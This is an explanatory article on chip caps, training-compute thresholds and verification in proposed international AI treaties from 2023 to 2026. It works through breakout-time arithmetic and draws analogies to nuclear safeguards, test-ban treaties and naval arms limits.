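# Chip caps and use limits in international AI treaty proposals, 2023 to 2026

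## AI chips, training compute and the treaty proposals

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have proposed chip caps and use limits for an international agreement on artificial intelligence. A chip cap limits how many AI chips, or how much computing capacity, a party may hold or produce. A use limit restricts what anyone may compute on AI chips, regardless of who holds them or how many there are. Most published drafts combine the two. The drafts are intended to keep states and companies from building dangerously capable AI, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

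*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the only acceptable course is to stop short of superintelligence until somebody knows how to give a very advanced system reliably human-friendly goals. It says that nobody knows how to do this yet, and that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction. It adds that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and war, so a government could want one even if it didn't fear extinction.

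### What the drafts count

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training and running AI models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives as prominent examples Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. Epoch AI is a research institute that produces much of the public data on AI hardware. Ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic, but at a higher cost. Delivering an AI application on general-purpose or outdated chips costs tens to thousands of times more, according to *AI Chips*, an older primer from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. Because of this gap, a treaty could regulate data-centre hardware and leave laptops alone, at least for now.

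The drafts measure computing in two units with similar names. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the additions and multiplications in a computation and measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s is the number of those operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or data centre. A slow data centre can therefore complete a very large training run if it has enough time. The quantities are so large that they are written as powers of ten. A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a treaty would ban a run, license it or require a report of it. It might be set at 10^24 (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) or at 10^27, which would exempt runs up to a thousand times larger.

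Analysts convert chips of different makes into H100-equivalents so that they can add them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

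The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's rated specifications and leaves out how fast the chip reaches its memory or exchanges data with other chips. Those omissions matter most when chips run trained models. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A treaty count in H100-equivalents would have shown only the 2.6-fold increase.

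AI models need chips for pre-training, post-training and inference. Pre-training starts with random values for the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) and adjusts them until the model predicts a huge body of text or other data well. Post-training adjusts the parameters further, using smaller sets of examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure reinforces whatever led to success. Inference is running a trained model, for example to produce a chatbot's reply, and it doesn't change the parameters.

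Pre-training and post-training both count as training runs. The same hardware can handle both training and inference, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes OpenAI using one fleet for research, training and serving around a billion users. Any use limit therefore depends on someone being able to tell which kind of work the hardware is doing. Reinforcement learning makes that harder because the model's practice attempts are themselves inference.

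### Why treaty authors reach for compute

In AI, "compute" means computing power. AI improves through more compute and through better algorithms and data. Of these, only compute consists of large, countable objects, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because frontier models, the most capable of their day, need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their draft also restricts research on algorithms, but for that it has to rely on legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers.

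Compute has also grown in step with capability. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from better chips. A treaty that limited only the number of chips would still allow longer runs and better chips, which is a good reason to limit computing speed or total FLOP as well.

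The other attraction is that few companies can make the hardware. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that calculates. The logic needs high-bandwidth memory stacked close beside it, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. TSMC also dominates packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into one unit, and no current alternative has comparable scale or yield.

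Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe this chain in *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. They conclude that an agreement could follow every new AI chip from fabrication to installation and that, in the worst case, its parties could halt production altogether. This seems technically right, but they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, and the owners of those few factories would presumably raise many. Controlling new production also would not, by itself, control chips already sold.

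Huawei designs its own AI chips in China, but so far it is a small exception to the concentrated supply chain. A report summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Smuggling is a larger problem. Epoch AI's median estimate is that traders had smuggled 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The United States was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China during that time, so a concentrated supply chain does not guarantee that anyone knows where the chips end up.

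### How much computing there is

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI for a worldwide total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips". The figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because it matches the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The two counts can differ greatly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 chips, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents.

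Not all of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go from delivery to operation, about 16 million were running; if it takes six, about 12 million. The stock tripled during 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI thought spending plans suggested it would roughly double or triple in 2026, bringing cumulative sales to between 40 and 60 million by the end of the year. Later sales data are consistent with this, as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Any chip cap set as a fixed number would have to account for this growth.

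Most of this hardware is under the jurisdiction of two governments. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

The use of AI chips is more scattered. The five frontier developers with the most chips probably had access to less than half of all working AI chips at that date. Much of the rest was likely used for recommender systems, image generators, biological models and the work of smaller language-model companies. A cap on all chips would also apply to these uses, while a ban on very large training runs would mostly not affect them.

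The largest AI data centers now draw as much power as a city. San Diego, for example, uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 in Memphis. These site estimates draw partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, and about one in five will be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

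The order changes when the sites are ranked by computing speed, because chips differ in efficiency. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 leads with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle has 818,000. The record was about 100,000 in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched in August 2024.

Public figures for training runs are less complete, because the leading companies disclose little and Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Scher and colleagues give estimates for two openly released models that they place near the frontier, about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5×10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The largest closed models almost certainly took far more. According to Epoch AI's account of chip users, a company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on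 the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

### The proposals in date order

Some of the works below are full draft agreements, while others describe only how the parties to an agreement could check each other's compliance.

- Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed ways to verify rules on large training runs by monitoring chips, and later authors still draw on them (Chinchilla was a language model from the company DeepMind).
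- Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, surveyed the means of catching a cheat, from satellite images and electricity records to inspections of chip factories.
- Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would ban training runs and computing speeds above fixed limits and license those in a band below.
- Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.
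- Andrea Miotti and colleagues, in the April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, would license developers and large training runs, with limits on computing speed ten times tighter than Aguirre's.
- Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (June 2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would combine a ban on runs above 10^25 FLOP with caps on chip production and controls on exports.
- Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (June 2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, catalogued up to a hundred separate measures for checking compliance.
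- Mauricio Baker and colleagues (July 2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, arranged such measures in six layers.
- Ben Harack and colleagues (July 2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined the same problem for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.
- Scher and colleagues (November 2025) would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and gather AI chips into monitored sites under a coalition led by the United States and China.

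Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of these works, leaving out Shavit's paper and the deterrence strategy. Four of the eight specify a training threshold, and their outright bans start at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The other four focus on verification and don't specify a threshold.

None of the texts listed here comes from a government. Aguirre is at the Future of Life Institute and Miotti is at ControlAI, which both campaign for limits on advanced AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from misaligned AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and present the draft as an end goal that governments could work towards in stages.

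## Limiting chips and limiting their use

Chip caps restrict possession of chips, and use limits restrict what people do with them. Both come in several forms. A third kind of rule only provides information. The table lists seven rules.

| Rule | What it fixes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips held | The AI chips, or total H100-equivalents, that a party may have | Restricts possession |
| Cap on chips produced | The AI chips that factories may make in a year | Restricts possession, with a delay |
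| Limit on unmonitored cluster size | The largest group of chips that may stand outside monitored sites | Restricts unmonitored possession |
| Registration | Nothing; owners declare type, number and location | Only informs |
| Cap on a facility's FLOP/s | The speed at which one site may compute | Mostly restricts possession |
| Training threshold | The total FLOP in one training run | Restricts activity |
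| Ban by purpose or research topic | The aim or subject of the work | Restricts activity |

Scher and colleagues set the limit on cluster size at 16 H100-equivalents. They count chips as one cluster if the chips are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips work on a job together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building are over the limit. The owner of a larger cluster may keep it only in a declared site open to inspectors.

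A cap on a facility's FLOP/s falls between a limit on chips and a limit on their use, because an operator can comply by installing fewer chips or by slowing down the ones it has. Someone could later speed the slowed chips up again.

Of the eight works that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include a cap on chip production. Their comparison has no category for the simplest kind of chip cap, a ceiling on the chips a country holds.

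### From a number of chips to a training run

One formula links the chips to the computing:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. A chip cap limits the number of chips. A cap on a facility's speed limits the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, and a training threshold limits the total computation used in training. Bans on research topics target better algorithms, which the formula doesn't include.

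Peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (FP16) and about twice as many at 8 bits (FP8). Scher and colleagues would count each 8-bit operation in full towards the threshold, despite its lower precision. The cases below assume FP8 and 50% utilisation. At FP16, the times given would double.

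The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, performs about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s at half of peak speed. At that rate it reaches 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval for a run, in about 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, in about two years. The owner of such a cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold without much trouble but would find the upper one impractical.

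A lawful fleet of 100,000 H100s that serves chatbot users from a declared site can perform about 10^20 FLOP/s, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 2.8 hours. In practice the run would take longer, because it needs preparation, chips fail, and efficiency falls as a run is split among more chips. Even if it took ten times as long, it would finish in a little over a day.

### Breakout time

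Breakout time is how long a party would need to complete a forbidden act after deciding to break the agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines it almost identically, as the time an actor would take to do particular prohibited AI activities. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes designing an AI pause to keep everyone so far from dangerous capabilities that others would catch a cheat well before the cheat reached them. The essay cites the Iran nuclear deal as a precedent and attributes that deal's collapse largely to politics unrelated to this part of its design.

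The computing part of breakout time is the forbidden FLOP divided by the working speed of the chips, so doubling the permitted stock halves it. If other governments need 90 days to notice a violation, agree on a response and carry it out, the chip cap would have to be low enough that the forbidden run takes at least 90 days. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap would be about 130 H100s per party. For 10^25 it would be 1,300, and for 10^27 it would be 130,000. For comparison, the New Carlisle site alone has 818,000 H100-equivalents.

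A major government seems unlikely to agree to a limit of 130 chips. If an agreement allows enough chips to be useful, it has to rely on someone checking what they do. In the November 2024 version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe one way to do this, which they call compute accounting. The operator records what its chips do, inspectors verify the record, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

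The formula shows how complete those accounts would have to be. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. The fleet of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so its operator could leave no more than about one chip-hour in 3,000 unexplained. Sixteen chips have only about 140,000 chip-hours in a year, too few for a run of that size, so their records don't need to be checked.

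The central trade-off between chip caps and use limits concerns how many chips to permit. A larger stock shortens breakout time, so more depends on verifying how the chips are used. A smaller stock reduces the need for verification but leaves less computing for lawful uses.

A high threshold makes the accounting easier. If the ban began at 10^27, the same operator could leave almost a third of its hours unexplained, but it could also lawfully train far more capable models. A low threshold leaves a safety margin. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly because they expect it to be below the dangerous level for current algorithms. If danger began at 10^27, the fleet of 100,000 chips would break the law within three hours but would need about 117 days to reach the dangerous level, so inspectors who caught the violation within a week would still be in time. The size of the margin is unknown because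 nobody knows where danger begins.

When the permitted stock is small, a violator's quickest route may be to acquire more chips first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI figures of 12 months to build the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre and around four months for the fastest frontier facility completed so far. The paper adds that smaller sites might be built faster. These figures assume that the violator can still buy or make the chips. If nobody had AI chips or the factories to make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed.

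Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leading developer and a follower. The visible gap between their AI systems stays constant, but the capacity to break out grows as they install more computing. A government that watched only the gap would overestimate how long it had to respond. This is a good argument for limiting growth in chip stocks even under an agreement that mainly limits use.

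In the same model, a party can break the agreement and still lose the race. In one calibration, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader observes a 36-month pause. The follower passes the frozen frontier, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches a more advanced milestone first, in month 39.6. Whether a given breakout time is too short therefore depends partly on what the cheater gains by breaking out.

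### The argument for limiting chips

The argument for a cap on chips held has four steps:

1. Training a dangerous AI takes at least a certain amount of computing.
2. A party with few enough chips would need months or years to do that much.
3. Other parties can count the chips, and can find and stop a violator within that time.
4. So a low enough cap prevents dangerous AI, whatever the chips are running.

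Under a cap of this kind, inspectors would not have to read anyone's code or judge whether a workload is harmless, which both companies and armies would appreciate. But step 1 of the argument weakens as algorithms improve, and step 3 fails if a party has a large hidden stock of chips. The argument also leaves out the benefits of AI that a cap would give up. *If you can't trust then verify*, another forum essay, accepts that governments could in theory stop the development of human-level AI at any time by seizing or destroying every chip capable of training. But it argues for allowing some uses and restricting others, because AI, like nuclear power, offers great benefits as well as great risks.

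The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, objects to counting and capping altogether. It argues that treating AI as a class of weapons is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over the industrial inputs to it. The objection is serious because a chip cap would restrict a whole industry along with any weapon. It doesn't imply that inspectors would miscount the chips, and the four steps need only the count and the time.

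A cap on production relies on three premises: AI chips typically last only a few years, very few factories can make them, and inspectors can watch a factory more easily than they can trace chips already in use. If the parties limit output, each country's stock will settle at roughly the number of chips it receives each year multiplied by a chip's lifetime in years. A country that receives 100,000 chips a year, each lasting four years, would have about 400,000. The cap's weakness is that it takes effect slowly, and the chips already sold are fast enough for any training run described in the draft treaties.

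Scher and colleagues suggest that the council governing their agreement could cap yearly chip production to stop a party from building up capacity for a rapid breakout, while still allowing replacements and modest growth. If monitoring the factories is not feasible, they say, the agreement could instead ban new AI chips completely.

The argument for capping a facility's speed assumes that a very large run is easiest to do in one place. The cap makes the run take longer, which gives inspectors time to act. Aguirre's proposal limits speed to 10^20 FLOP/s and bans runs above 10^27 FLOP, so a single site would need at least 116 days to reach the second limit, even at perfect utilisation. Several sites working together could reach it sooner, so the argument also assumes that someone monitors the links between sites.

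One proposed limit on possessing chips would also give states an incentive to accept limits on their use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. A state that later complied could regain access. The paper states that the main aim is to limit what adversaries, China in particular, can buy or build, so the proposal fits poorly with treaties that need China as a founding member.

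### The argument for limiting use

The argument for a use limit has more steps, and more of them are about inspectors:

1. Only some computations are dangerous, chiefly the training of more capable models.
2. The other uses of AI chips are worth a great deal.
3. Inspectors can tell the dangerous computations from the rest.
4. They can do so, and governments can act, before a violation does its harm.
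5. So a rule on computing can prevent the danger at a much lower cost than removing the chips.

Steps 3 and 4 are doubtful. A large fleet can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP before an inspector could reach the site, so step 4 can't depend on catching the run partway through. It needs approval before the run starts, chips configured so they can't train efficiently, or a threshold set well below the dangerous level of compute.

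Scher and colleagues describe the choice in much the same way in the notes to their articles on consolidating chips and verifying their use. Either nobody has the necessary hardware, because AI chips don't exist, or people have it and monitoring ensures that they don't use it to develop superintelligence. They choose monitoring because it lets people keep using existing services such as today's versions of ChatGPT. They acknowledge the worry that breakout time would then be too short, but reply that strong verification, with the political will to enforce it, would probably be enough. They aren't convinced that a longer breakout time justifies shutting off all AI chips.

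Scher and colleagues' confidence depends on inspectors being physically present, because existing chips have too few security features to be monitored reliably from a distance. They consider gathering the chips at declared sites the only feasible option short of destroying them. If inspectors still couldn't get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The draft therefore uses both kinds of limit. It caps each cluster outside the monitored sites at 16 H100-equivalents, which gives a breakout time of about two years. Inside the sites, the number of chips has no fixed ceiling, breakout takes hours, and the limit depends almost entirely on verifying how the chips are used.

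Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can predict that confidently before training it. A training threshold limits FLOP instead, because they are easy to define, a developer can estimate them in advance, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models.

A ban by purpose directly targets what the proposals aim to prevent and covers gains that need no extra compute, but it is much harder to apply. An analysis from Uppsala University (2026) points out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while one GPU cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A chemical weapons inspector only has to establish that a substance is present, whereas an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. People qualified to make that judgement are expensive. The analysis puts inspectors' pay at existing arms-control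 bodies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers on frontier AI.

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans any attempt to develop superintelligence and presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation has that aim, so inspectors would not have to prove intent in those cases. For research that stays under the compute limits, someone would still have to decide what counts as an advance towards superintelligence.

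The argument for registration is the simplest. Nobody can cap or monitor chips without knowing where they are, and tracing them gets harder the longer governments wait. Registration also places very little burden on lawful users. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) finds that every plan it reviews needs substantial control over computing, through chip tracking, monitoring of data centres or limits on manufacturing, and it calls for international tracking to begin soon.

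On its own, a register gives poor warning of misuse. Scher and colleagues would have parties update theirs every 90 days, but the fleet of 100,000 H100s could break the training ban in 2.8 hours. An article in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and foreign policy, argues for agreements that only require sharing information, provided they cover activity as well as chips. In its scenario, the United States and China keep competing but accept limited monitoring of training, including logs of how data centres have used their chips. The article concedes that an agreement providing only warning is weaker than a cap on capability, but still considers it useful. Two governments that reject any limit might well agree to this kind of monitoring.

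### Four hard cases

A country that switches off 100,000 H100s and lets inspectors seal the building fully complies with any limit on use, but a cap on chips held would still count those chips. Scher and colleagues would count even broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Sealing is useful because a broken seal raises the alarm at once. But breakout then takes only as long as a restart plus the same 2.8 hours, so sealing protects much less than destruction does.

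An inference fleet that switches to training is harder to notice. The chips don't move, the register stays accurate and the facility's speed doesn't change, so only the training threshold applies to the switch. Scher and Thiergart suggest making it physically harder by connecting the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry a chatbot's text but not the far larger volumes of data that chips exchange in a big training run. A violator would first have to rewire the building, which adds to breakout time and gives inspectors something to see.

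The fleet could also be used only for inference, running an existing AI that does research towards superintelligence. No training threshold would apply, and only a ban based on the purpose of the work would cover it. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought existing AIs were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but that judgement is more than a year old and needs regular checking.

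A cap on the chips located in a country doesn't cover chips that its companies rent abroad, and a register of chip locations doesn't show who is using them. Scher and colleagues note that the export controls they propose would not stop countries outside the agreement from renting chips inside it. But those chips would be monitored, and the parties could also ban such rentals. Two of the eight works that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require computing providers to verify their customers' identities. For the other parties, renting still seems safer than exporting, because the host can cut off a tenant but can't easily recover chips it has sold. That advantage ends once the tenant finishes its training run and downloads the model.

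The last case is a set of clusters that each stay just under the size limit. Nine groups of 16 H100s would cost about $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Together they could reach 10^24 FLOP in 81 days, on the optimistic assumption that slow connections between them wouldn't delay the work. Scher and colleagues' definition covers this case because it counts chips that work on a job together as one cluster, wherever they are, but an inspector in any one of the nine rooms would find only 16 chips, which is legal.

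Scher and Thiergart expect a covert violator to spread its training out in this way, and conclude that monitors may have to cover even relatively small data centres. Scher and colleagues would ban research into distributed training and have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales. They would not register every chip, because they expect few to be unaccounted for once inspectors have catalogued the larger clusters, although on these figures 144 missing H100s would be enough for this kind of training.

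## The nuclear models: counting material and banning tests

People designing rules for AI chips have borrowed from nuclear inspectors, who have spent about fifty years checking whether small quantities have gone missing from large stocks. Chip tracking resembles the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for uranium and plutonium. A ban on large training runs resembles the treaties that banned or limited nuclear tests. The nearest precedents for a chip cap are agreements that limit the number of warships or missiles.

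### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The agency concentrates on the material because getting it is the hardest part of making a bomb, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

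Each country declares where its material is and how much it has. Plant operators keep accounts for separate areas of each plant, and at the end of an accounting period they compare the books with a physical count. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

With perfect measurements, the result at a plant where no material was diverted would always be zero. But uranium and plutonium often pass through a plant as powder or liquid, which nobody can measure perfectly. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, about 80 kg could disappear and look like measurement error.

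To decide how large a loss matters, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, which its *Safeguards Glossary* defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that bombs and most reactors rely on) if the uranium is highly enriched, meaning at least 20% uranium-235, and 75 kg of uranium-235 if it is less enriched. The 80 kg of plutonium in the example would therefore be ten significant quantities. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

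A significant quantity is partly a policy choice. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. It is already short of money, with a verification budget of only about $150 million in 2022. Negotiators choosing a training threshold would face similar pressure, since a lower threshold requires more complete accounts.

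The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb components. It puts this conversion time at seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the country already has the necessary factories and has tested its methods. According to Baker, inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The shortest of these intervals is longer than the conversion time for plutonium metal, so a country could in principle make bomb components between two routine visits, though randomly timed inspections reduce that risk.

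Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact and the footage shows that nobody opened it, inspectors can trust their last measurement. The IAEA's list of tricks to watch for includes borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection, replacing fuel with dummies, and removing a little at a time so that the loss looks like measurement error. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch a large theft, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch many small ones.

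Baker found no known case in which a country diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the agency's standard safeguards for countries without nuclear weapons. Yet Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons through secret facilities while under those safeguards, which had never been good at finding undeclared sites. Part of Iraq's programme ran in buildings next to ones inspectors visited. A chip register could fail in the same way if a country kept unlisted chips at a secret site, even if inspectors could account for every listed chip.

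After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, governments agreed on an Additional Protocol, which countries can adopt on top of the standard safeguards. It requires them to declare more of their nuclear industry and gives inspectors access to almost any location, normally at 24 hours' notice. The protocol has a good record so far, but few countries have tested it. The IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. It reported for 2021 that 132 countries had both the standard safeguards and the protocol, and that it was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

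### Banning and limiting nuclear tests

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, and moved their testing underground. They left underground tests out of the ban because seismologists could not reliably distinguish the smaller ones from earthquakes, and the governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow.

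The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons. This limit was about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and a hundredth of that of the largest American test. It left plenty of room for developing weapons. The number was also an openly political choice. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations had to draft the text with a blank for the limit, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev would fill in at their summit.

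The 1974 treaty covered weapons tests, but both countries were also interested in using nuclear explosions for engineering, such as digging canals. A government could have described a large weapons test as a construction project. According to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the American government considered the treaty incomplete without a companion treaty, so it did not seek ratification until the two sides had agreed on one. A treaty that banned large training runs only for some purposes would likewise encourage false claims about what a run was for.

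The companion treaty of 1976 limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, but it also had to cover several explosions set off together, as an engineer might want. The text reproduced by the National Academies allows a group of explosions to exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side can identify each one. The total could never exceed 1,500 kilotons, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The equivalent for AI would be to count all the computing that goes into one model, including later rounds of training, towards the threshold.

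Neither treaty entered into force until December 1990, although both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime. Ronald Reagan later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it. Estimating the power of a distant explosion is difficult because seismic waves travel differently through different kinds of rock. The two governments eventually resolved the dispute, and they replaced the original verification rules with stricter ones before ratifying the treaties.

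The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Eight of them had not done so when Baker wrote in 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. The treaty's monitoring network works anyway. It has about 300 planned or completed stations, which record waves in rock, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Governments that can't yet agree on a chip treaty could also start by paying for the means to monitor one.

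### Ceilings on warships and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, and capped any one ship at 35,000 tons. A chip treaty could similarly set a national total in H100-equivalents and a maximum for each site. The naval treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide.

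The naval treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but didn't limit the number of cruisers, so navies built many at or near that size. Chip designers could respond to a cap similarly, by making processors that fall just outside the cap's definition of an AI chip. Many Japanese officers also resented the treaty's ratio, which gave Japan three tons for every five of America's. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended two years later. A chip cap that froze the current shares of computing would set the ratio between the United States and China at about seven to one.

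START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Missiles are easier to count than the warheads inside them, so the treaty counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same set number of warheads. The H100-equivalent similarly assigns a value to each type of chip. Under New START, the successor treaty of 2010, inspectors counted the warheads directly. The host country opened the front of the missile and put soft covers over the warheads, so that inspectors could see how many there were but not how they were built.

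Each side told the other where its missiles were, gave some of them serial numbers and accepted a limited number of inspections a year. The two countries used satellites to look for undeclared missiles. They also posted monitors outside three missile plants to check anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Baker suggests that the same system could work at chip factories. Monitors there would have a much harder job because an AI chip fits in a briefcase.

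The United States announced in 2001 that both sides had met the START I ceilings. Neither government is widely thought to have tried to keep far more weapons than the treaties allowed. That is encouraging, but it also means nobody knows whether the inspections would have caught such an attempt.

### Chips as material, training runs as tests

The table shows how these precedents correspond to the parts of an AI treaty.

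| Nuclear or naval term | Counterpart in an AI treaty | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | A physical input that inspectors can count |
| Significant quantity | The computing needed for a forbidden run | The size of loss that matters |
| Conversion time | Breakout time | The time available for a response |
| Nuclear test | Training run | An event that a treaty can forbid |
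| Yield limit | Training threshold | The line between permitted and forbidden events |
| Ceiling on ships or missiles | Chip cap | The largest stock a party may hold |

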